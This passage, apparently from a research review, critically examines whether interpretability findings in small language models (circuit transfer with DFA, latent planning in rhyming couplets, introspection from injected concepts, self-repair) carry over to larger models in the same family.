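The 1B Llama model has 528 heads and MLP blocks, so its scores form a list $s_S$ of 528 numbers. The 3B model has 700 components. DFA converts one list into the other with a matrix $W$ of 528 rows and 700 columns, about 370,000 adjustable numbers:

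$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W$$

Training $W$ requires a way to tell whether the predicted scores are any good. DFA passes each one through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a mask $m_L = \sigma(\hat{s}_L)$ with one value per component of the large model. The large model then runs with every component's activity mixed according to its mask value:

$$\tilde{A}^{(j)} = m_L^{(j)} A^{(j)}_{\text{clean}} + \left(1 - m_L^{(j)}\right) A^{(j)}_{\text{corrupt}}$$

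A component with a mask value of 0.9 gets 90% of its clean activity and 10% of its corrupted activity. If the mask favours the right components, the model should answer as it does on the clean prompt. The training loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}\left(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intervened}}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{j} m_L^{(j)}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities under the mask are from its normal ones. The other term is the average mask value, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this term, $W$ could set every mask value to 1 and restore the whole model. Once $W$ is trained, researchers multiply it by the small model's scores for a task and rank the large model's components by the result.

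### What the score measures

Shao and colleagues took their tasks and their score from a benchmark for circuit-finding methods that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, had set up. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with every component corrupted. A circuit scores 0 if it recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. Because any one circuit size would be an arbitrary choice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of components to all of them, and takes the area under the curve. This area is the circuit performance ratio:

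$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of components kept.

A useless ranking, one that recovers nothing until every component is back, scores 0.25 on this measure. The two largest sizes are 50% and 100%, so the estimated curve stays at 0 up to 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1, which leaves a triangle of area $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$. Random rankings in the DFA experiments do score about 0.25. A CPR near 1 means that even small circuits match the full model. Scores can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that push against the right answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

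Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that large circuits dominate the score. Four fifths of the range of $k$ covers circuits that keep at least a fifth of the model's components. A ranking whose top half recovered 58% of the behaviour, and whose smaller circuits recovered nothing, would score 0.48. DFA's best score on multiple-choice questions for the 3B Llama model is also 0.48, so the score alone is not evidence of a small, well-defined circuit.

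### Tasks, transfer settings and controls

The six tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). A typical colour question states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and lists four options, so it tests whether a model can find the right letter rather than what it knows.

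Shao and colleagues trained $W$ in three ways:

- on the same task they tested, with different examples;
- on a close relative, such as addition for subtraction or easy science questions for hard ones;
- on every task except the one they tested, which they call zero-shot transfer.

Zero-shot transfer matters most for the proxy argument, because a researcher would want to apply $W$ to behaviours that nobody has studied in the large model. In some cases, zero-shot training had far more data than same-task training. For the colour questions it used 65,170 examples against 110, which may explain why zero-shot transfer did better (0.48 against 0.41 on the 3B model).

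The first of four controls left $W$ at its random starting values. The second trained $W$ normally but shuffled the small model's scores before using them. The third shuffled the columns of $W$, so that each prediction went to the wrong component. The fourth used no training and linked layers at similar relative depths.

When predicting the 3B Llama model's circuits from the 1B model's, zero-shot DFA beat all four controls on all six tasks. The best control scored 0.30 on the colour questions. Matching layers by depth scored 0.25 on every task, the same as chance, which is further evidence that we shouldn't expect a flagship to keep its circuits at the same relative depths.

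### Recovery above chance

Shao and colleagues report DFA's score as a percentage of the score that attribution patching gets when researchers run it directly on the large model. This treats 0.25 as an achievement. A random ranking would "recover" 25% of a reference score of 1.0. Subtracting the random baseline from both numbers gives a fairer figure:

$$R = \frac{\text{DFA} - \text{random}}{\text{direct} - \text{random}}$$

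The table below shows the multiple-choice results recalculated this way. The DFA column uses the better of same-task and zero-shot training, and the last column gives the best control score.

| Small → large model | DFA | Direct attribution | Random | Reported recovery | Recovery above random | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 103% | 105% | 0.30 |
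| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 50% | 34% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 45% | 27% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 28% | 6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 33% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 29% | 6% | 0.38 |

The correction barely changes the first row but removes most of the apparent success in the Qwen rows. The share of a larger Qwen model's circuit that a small one reveals is closer to 10% than to the reported 30% or so, and even 10% is doubtful, because at least one control did better than DFA in all three Qwen pairs. When the scores came from plain attribution patching, shuffled scores from the 0.5B model predicted the 3B model's circuit better (0.57) than the real ones did (0.37). Shao and colleagues write that DFA beats simple baselines "in all cases", but their own controls for Qwen contradict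 this. The test set for this task also has only 50 questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The results are similar when averaged over all the tasks. Zero-shot DFA recovers about 44% of the above-chance score when going from the 1B to the 8B Llama model, 27% from 3B to 8B, and 6% to 8% in the Qwen pairs.

The 103% has a different problem, a weak reference. Averaged over the six tasks, direct attribution on the 3B model scores 0.38, not far above the 0.25 of a random ranking. It scores 0.25 on subtraction, 0.26 on addition and 0.28 on IOI, so on half the tasks it hardly found a circuit and is easy to match. With another variant of attribution, DFA's recovery on addition is 322%, because DFA scored 0.82 and the reference 0.25. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't fix this, because it leaves a denominator of about zero.

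The Llama rows also don't show transfer getting worse as the gap between the models widens, although that is how Shao and colleagues describe them. DFA's own score is nearly constant, at 0.48, 0.51 and 0.46. Recovery halves because direct attribution works much better on the 8B model. This undercuts their explanation for why DFA sometimes beats the reference, which is that attribution gives cleaner results on small models than on large ones. In their tables, direct attribution averages 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B model and 0.73 on the 8B model. (The table for the 1B model labels the attribution method slightly differently.)

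Direct attribution does not give the highest possible score, though the tables call it an "upper bound". Mueller and colleagues found that circuits made of connections usually score higher than circuits made of whole components. On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, their best method for connections scored 2.08, while direct attribution to whole components scored 0.63 in the DFA experiments. The two studies measure circuit size differently, so these scores are only roughly comparable. Arora and colleagues skipped attribution and trained a mask directly on each model, much as DFA trains $W$. Their method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Shao and colleagues did not compare DFA with a mask trained on the large model alone, which is the obvious alternative.

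### What the small model contributes

DFA uses both the small model and the large one to predict the large model's circuit. Each training step runs the large model on clean and corrupted prompts and passes the error back through it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the compute this requires and argue that it is worthwhile over many tasks, because a trained $W$ can be reused with almost no further compute. That may be true for a developer, but an outsider could not use DFA to learn about Claude Opus from Haiku, because training $W$ requires access to the internals of both models.

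Training on the large model also makes it hard to tell how much of the prediction came from the small one. For any nonzero list of scores $s_S$ and any mask, some matrix $W$ maps the scores to the mask. So if the small model's scores for a task are roughly the same on every example, same-task training could find a good mask for the large model while using those scores as little more than a label for the task.

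Zero-shot transfer is a better test, though the arithmetic of training limits it too. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted scores $\hat{s}_L$, the derivative with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = s_S^{\top} g$$

Training therefore updates each small-model head's row of $W$ only in proportion to that head's score. A head that matters for none of the training tasks keeps roughly its random starting row, which is no use for prediction. With plain gradient descent, the prediction for a new task is essentially a blend of what $W$ learned about the training tasks, weighted by how similar the small model's scores for the new task are to its scores for each training task. DFA trained on arithmetic and school science could not be expected to map the circuit for refusing a harmful request.

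Such a blend can work well even if the two models don't correspond deeply, because circuits made of whole components look alike across tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five of the same six tasks in models that include Llama-3.2-3B. Silencing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on another task about as much as silencing that other task's circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. The circuits shared most of their components, largely MLP blocks. A general-purpose mask for the 3B model might therefore do fairly well on any of DFA's tasks.

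The controls leave this possibility open. Shuffling the small model's scores produces a list that resembles no task, so $W$ unsurprisingly does badly with it. A more informative control would use the small model's real scores for the wrong task, for example by predicting the subtraction circuit from its IOI scores. If that prediction were as good as the one from its subtraction scores, the small model would be contributing nothing specific to subtraction.

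Failures of DFA are just as ambiguous. On IOI in GPT-2 Medium, direct attribution scores 1.42, while DFA with GPT-2 Small as its source scores 0.22 after training on IOI and 0.25 zero-shot. Merullo and colleagues found the same types of IOI component in both models, so DFA misses a mechanism the two models share. A low DFA result may therefore come from the attribution scores or the training of $W$, and is poor evidence that two sibling models work differently.

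Two variations tried on the 1B and 3B Llama models both did worse zero-shot. Replacing $W$ with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 on same-task tests but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 zero-shot. The more flexible map fits the large model's tasks better but generalises worse. Training $W$ to reproduce the large model's attribution scores instead of its behaviour gave only 0.31 zero-shot, which is unsurprising because those scores are weak.

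Shao and colleagues also report that mapping from a larger model to a smaller one is often easier than the reverse. They tested one pair, from 3B to 1B. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.46 for same-task training but stayed at 0.44 for zero-shot transfer. If the asymmetry is real, it weakens the case for using small models as proxies, since that always requires mapping from the smaller model to the larger one.

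The Llama results may also overstate how well a smaller model's circuit predicts a larger one's, since Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from an 8B parent. The largest target has 8B parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

### Transferring features instead of components

Even a perfect version of DFA would only produce a list of heads and MLP blocks, and its training doesn't require a head in the small model to map to a head that does the same job in the larger one. Finding out whether a flagship uses "Texas" as an intermediate step requires transferring features.

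Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of sibling models in Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. These maps, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix and add a constant, let them transfer a whole dictionary of features from the smaller model to the larger one. When they transferred a dictionary from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of the activity it left unexplained doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. The transferred dictionary was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. In Pythia, further training from a transferred dictionary reached the same quality as training from scratch with 30% to 50% less compute.

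Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred features can only read from and write to a subspace of the larger model's residual stream that has no more dimensions than the smaller model's. They can't capture anything the larger model represents outside that subspace, so the method can help to confirm that a feature is present in a flagship but can't show that the flagship has no others.

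Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language worked well in the 9B model for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports that affine maps can preserve the effect of steering vectors moved from small models to large ones.

These maps have an advantage over DFA as evidence because researchers can fit them without any examples of the behaviour being studied. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps without text about the concept, so a direction can work in the second model only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map already links. The study also derives different rules for the two main uses of a direction. To steer, researchers map the vector $\delta$ from model A to model B as $M_{A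 \to B}\,\delta$. To detect a concept, they apply the transpose of the reverse map to model A's detector $w$, as $M_{B \to A}^{\top} w$. A feature taken from a smaller model may therefore need to be translated differently for monitoring than for steering.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the DFA test on another model family or a larger target. The closest work, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), trains a neural network on labelled examples of circuits and uses it to predict the circuits of new combinations of model and task. It builds on InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain known circuits, which avoids DFA's problem of a weak reference. Its results are preliminary, and it doesn't test prediction from a small model to a larger one in the same family.

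## Mechanisms that appear only as models grow

The assumption that a flagship and its small sibling do a task the same way is least safe for abilities that small models barely have. Planning ahead is the best-studied example, and the evidence for it starts with Haiku.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku writes one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise rhyming couplets, writing a sensible second line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

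Tracing the word "rabbit" showed that important parts of the circuit were at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on the "it" that ends the first line activated features for that sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These planned-word features then fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activated features that typically precede comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku rewrote the line to lead up to "habit". In another test, they suppressed both words and activated a "green" feature taken from a different poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

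The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned-word features in only about half the poems it studied. Either Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises some of its rhymes or the dictionary lacks features for some planned words.

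### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned the rhyme example into a definition of latent planning that researchers can test on other models. The definition requires both forward and backward planning. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and later writes a word $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$. The model plans forward if, at that point in its reading, it already has an internal representation of $t$ that causes it to write $t$ at position $n+k$. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words in between that make $t$ fit.

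When writing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and ablating that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

This standard is stricter than the one in most earlier work, which relied on probes, small classifiers that predict a future word from a model's activity. A probe could easily predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but that model doesn't need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen also tried probes on a story-writing task, and in some models the probes often predicted which animal the next sentence would introduce. But when the researchers replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the story switched to that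 animal less than 10% of the time.

They also distinguish their question from some earlier research, such as a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on whether language models plan ahead for future tokens. That paper concentrated on representations that don't help predict the next token. Backward planning requires representations that do, because the planned word has to affect the choice of the words before it.

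### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen traced five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on behaviour only. Each of their three main tasks requires a small grammatical choice that depends on a later word:

| Task | Prompt | Expected continuation | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458, of which 105 need "an" |
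| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo ("the octopus") | 411, of which 188 need "la" |

A model can do well by always writing "a", regardless of the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall separately for each article, which is how often a model wrote "a" when "a" was correct and "an" when "an" was correct. All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model's recall for "an" was above 0.8.

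The size at which models succeeded varied by task. On the is/are task, the two smallest models failed whenever the answer was "is", the 4B model scored slightly below chance, and the larger models were perfect. On the Spanish task, recall for "la" rose with size but never exceeded 0.6, and the models had few planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

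The small models failed even though they could subtract. They gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate after a wrong verb, often because they changed the number to agree with it. The smaller models' response to a wrong verb therefore did not predict the larger models' response.

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, "accountant" features are active at the word "is" and feed features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers identified planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on examples the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more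 likely on examples the model had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

The plan works partly through separate "say an" features, rather than only through the direct effect of the "accountant" features on "an". When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions became much weaker.

Amplifying the planning features also worked on the 4B and 8B models. This is the best evidence that a small model can have an early form of a mechanism that is barely visible in its behaviour. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases, while the two smallest seldom had any. The 4B and 8B models apparently have the connection from the plan to the article but don't reliably activate the plan. However, amplifying the features fivefold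 is well outside normal operation, so the result shows that the connection exists but not how often the models use it.

### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and each model then wrote a second line for each. About 60% of the 14B model's lines rhymed, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

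The circuit in the larger models looks like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The models write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line ending make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads then carry over features for the first line's final sound, which promote a rhyming word.

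To test for forward planning, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their normal activity. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that they rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines that the models had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the words in the steered lines had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did so about equally often in both sets. When the model completed the steered lines without steering, it used the old rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. Steering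 had changed the earlier words in the lines, but those words did not lead up to the new rhyme.

This negative result is not conclusive. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favoured planning. A few of the 14B model's graphs contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in children's stories, some of the larger models' sentences changed to fit the planned word, as in "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the planned word, stayed coherent and changed the words leading up to it to fit.

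Hanna and Ameisen think planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn separately, for each kind of task, how to work back from a goal, and the mechanisms for articles and couplets are different. Pretraining also does little to reward planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. If so, a flagship could plan more than its small sibling because of its training as well as its size.

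### Planning in one model and improvisation in another

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a future word and suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the future word. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

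Gemma-2-2B and Haiku both reach "Austin" through "Texas", but on the rhyming task only Haiku seems to plan its rhyme. Gemma-2-2B would therefore have been a good proxy for Haiku on the first task and a misleading one on the second. The difference wouldn't have shown in its answers, because it produced an acceptable rhyme. The comparison is imperfect because Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, while Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

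Nainani and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-2B plans on some programming problems. One problem required a formula containing the factor $(n+2)$. Just before the model opened the first bracket, a feature was already promoting the "2". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive solution that failed the tests. A feature for "2" is less convincing evidence of a plan than one for "rabbit", because so many computations could use it. Still, testing only poems would have wrongly suggested that this model never plans.

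Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded that planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters, though weaker in the smaller ones. They studied 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines, then used the difference between the averages for two sounds as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity at the last word of a first line changed the rhyme in every model.

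However, that result doesn't distinguish planning a rhyme in advance from searching for one late. Changing the activity at the rhyme word also changes the information a model later retrieves from that word, even if it retrieves it only at the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues ran a better test of whether a line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line, deleted the last word of the second and asked the model to complete it. Every model supplied the right sound more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this, because a couplet that begins with a line about night is likely to continue with words that suggest "light". But lines written under steering led to the new rhyme sound about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. Topic is a weaker explanation for those lines, although the steering vectors could also carry some of the meaning of the rhyme words.

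The same group found that steering a model towards a particular answer changed its choice of "a" or "an" in all 23 models. This is compatible with the smallest Qwen-3 models never choosing "an" without steering, because strong steering can bring out a connection that a model doesn't normally use.

### A mechanism missing from every smaller sibling

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came closest to testing whether a mechanism's absence in small models predicts its absence in a larger one. They used pairs of couplet openings that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one token from the run on one opening into the run on the other, then counted how often the second line rhymed with the first opening's last word. Each figure below comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs, with activity copied at all layers.

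| Model | Copying at the rhyme word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model relies on the line break when rhyming. When Ma and Rui copied activity one layer at a time, the rhyme word mattered in the early layers, and the line break replaced it at around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only those heads' outputs redirected 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best layer.

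A researcher who correctly described the mechanism in the 12B model would have been wrong to assume that the 27B model works the same way, because the two share only the early part, in which the rhyme word matters. The experiment locates information about the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the 27B model has already chosen a particular word, as Haiku had with "rabbit", or that it plans backward.

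These results also allow a rough estimate of how much a negative finding in a small model should count. By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds that the flagship has the mechanism by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{not found in the small model} \mid \text{flagship has it})}{P(\text{not found in the small model} \mid \text{flagship lacks it})}$$

A factor near zero would make the negative finding strong evidence that the flagship lacks the mechanism, and a factor of 1 would make it no evidence either way. None of the three smaller Gemma-3 models relied on the line break, although the largest does. None of the eight smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models relied on it, and neither did the largest ones tested in those families. The factor is therefore $(3/3)/(8/8) = 1$. This is only an illustration, because models in one family aren't independent samples. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models, which Ma and Rui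 didn't test, might also rely on the line break.

Gemma-3 was the only family whose largest model came to rely on the line break, and its smallest model already stored the rhyme there. Ma and Rui trained probes to read the coming rhyme at the line break and at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe did better at every size, by 0.11 in the 1B model and 0.38 in the 27B model. In the small Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

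Only one family shows this pattern, so it could be a coincidence. Probes also found the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, though neither model relies on it. But if the pattern held in other families, a small model would be more useful for suggesting where to look in the flagship than for ruling out mechanisms there.

Size alone doesn't explain which models rely on the line break. Among the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect was not pronounced in a newer 12-billion-parameter model from the same company or in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though both are larger than Gemma2 9B.

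### Introspection across Claude models

Planning studies have mostly used open models. For Claude, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is a rare study that runs the same experiment on model internals across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Lindsey tested whether nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, could notice and report a change to their own activity.

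To obtain a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity on similar prompts about other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, reported the injection before mentioning the word, and remained coherent.

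Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. No released model reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. The 20% is a best case, because Lindsey tested each model at many layers and injection strengths and compared the highest scores. The two Opus models also did best on a task that required both reporting an injected word and copying out an unrelated sentence.

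The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of size. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the test and also among the most recent. Among the other seven models, capability predicted success poorly. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of its generation, did not stand out.

Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share the released models' pretraining but have different post-training, intended to minimise refusals. The helpful-only versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus detected injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some of the older released models were reluctant to take part in such exercises. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model used in the best-known circuit traces, therefore has some of this ability, but its post-training can hide it.

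Introspection also seems to involve several mechanisms. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually said no, but less often if Lindsey had injected the same concept earlier in the conversation. In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the layers, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. A researcher who found one of these abilities in a smaller model couldn't infer from it how the other works in the flagship.

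In another test, researchers asked models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. All the models represented the word internally, but the representation lasted to the final layer in the Claude 3 models and faded earlier in Opus 4.1. A monitor designed on a Claude 3 model to read the final layer would miss the word in Opus 4.1.

### Differences that come from training

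Open models make it possible to check what post-training contributes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses public checkpoints from each stage of *OLMo-3.1-32B*'s training to find when the ability to detect injections appears. The pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on example answers both reported injections whether or not there were any. The model's reports first distinguished the two cases after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Lindsey likewise found that no pretrained Claude model detected injections more often than it raised false alarms.

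In the same study, ablating the direction associated with refusal in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model's size and pretraining did not change. Two models in the same family could therefore differ this much in detection despite having equal capacity for introspection, if one had learned more strongly to deny having internal states.

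Even the prompt can determine whether the ability is visible. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then removed the injection before asking about it. When they asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal of the injection inside the model built up from around layer 48 of 64 and shrank in the last few layers.

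Larger models responded inconsistently. With the same explanation, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for the 32B model, but the explanation lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt that makes a mechanism visible in a small model may therefore not do so in a larger one, and may even obscure it.

Introspection tests are also harder to interpret on small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" by the same amount when they asked about an injected thought as when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias. A yes-or-no question that measures introspection in a flagship can therefore measure a general tendency to agree in a small model.

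Hahami and colleagues asked models which of five sentences contained the injection, so guessing would score 20%. At the best layer and strength, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at most 20%, about 65% and about 88%, respectively. On their own, these figures suggest that the ability appears somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

Hahami and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1B model to locate injections among ten sentences, and its average accuracy across layers and strengths rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would score 10%. After the same kind of training, the 8B model averaged only 28.3%. One billion parameters are evidently enough for the task, so the 1B model's original failure was not due to a lack of capacity. It is unclear whether the training uncovered an existing ability or created a new one. They favour the first explanation, partly because the 1B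 model also improved at judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task it had not trained on. But its average on that task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, close to the 50% that guessing would score.

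## How redundancy changes what a trace can show

Researchers accept a mechanism in a trace once an intervention has confirmed it. Lindsey and colleagues trusted the "Texas" step largely because changing those features changed Haiku's answer. For the proxy argument to hold, the same intervention has to support the same conclusion in the flagship. It may not if one model works better than the other after losing a part. This ability is usually called redundancy, a word that covers at least three different arrangements.

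Parallel pathways all support the answer at the same time in a normal run. Haiku's direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and its route through "Texas" may be an example. Backup components contribute little until others stop working, and then contribute more. Counterweights oppose the answer in a normal run, but do so less when the signal they oppose disappears. Backups and counterweights both cause self-repair, in which a model's output partly recovers after an ablation.

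### A worked example

Suppose a model prefers "Austin" to "Houston" by a logit margin of 3, with path A contributing 2 and path B contributing 1. If nothing else changed, removing A would reduce the margin to 1, a drop equal to A's full contribution. The model would still answer "Austin", so a researcher who checked only the answer would see no effect.

Now suppose that B is also a backup, and that its contribution rises to 2.5 when A is gone. The margin falls only from 3 to 2.5. The measured drop is 0.5, and the share of A's effect that it hides is

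$$\frac{2 - 0.5}{2} = 75\%$$

A counterweight can produce the same drop. Suppose A contributes 2, B contributes 2.5 and a counterweight C contributes −1.5, so the margin is again 3. If C's opposition depends entirely on A, removing A also takes C to zero, and the margin is again 2.5. But here no other component has replaced A's contribution. A's net effect was only 0.5 to begin with, because C was cancelling the other 1.5.

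Removing A and B together distinguishes the two cases. With the backup, removing A alone causes a drop of 0.5 and removing B alone causes a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 3, twice the sum of the separate drops. With the counterweight, the separate drops are 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to the joint drop of 3.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied transformers on two algorithmic tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one. Removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage predicted from removing them one at a time.

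### The Hydra effect and repair of single heads

Self-repair is best known as the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The name comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer changed.

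Ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. It also made some late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the top answer, lower it less. Together, these two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The attention layers did most of the repair after early ablations, and by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs did almost all of it.

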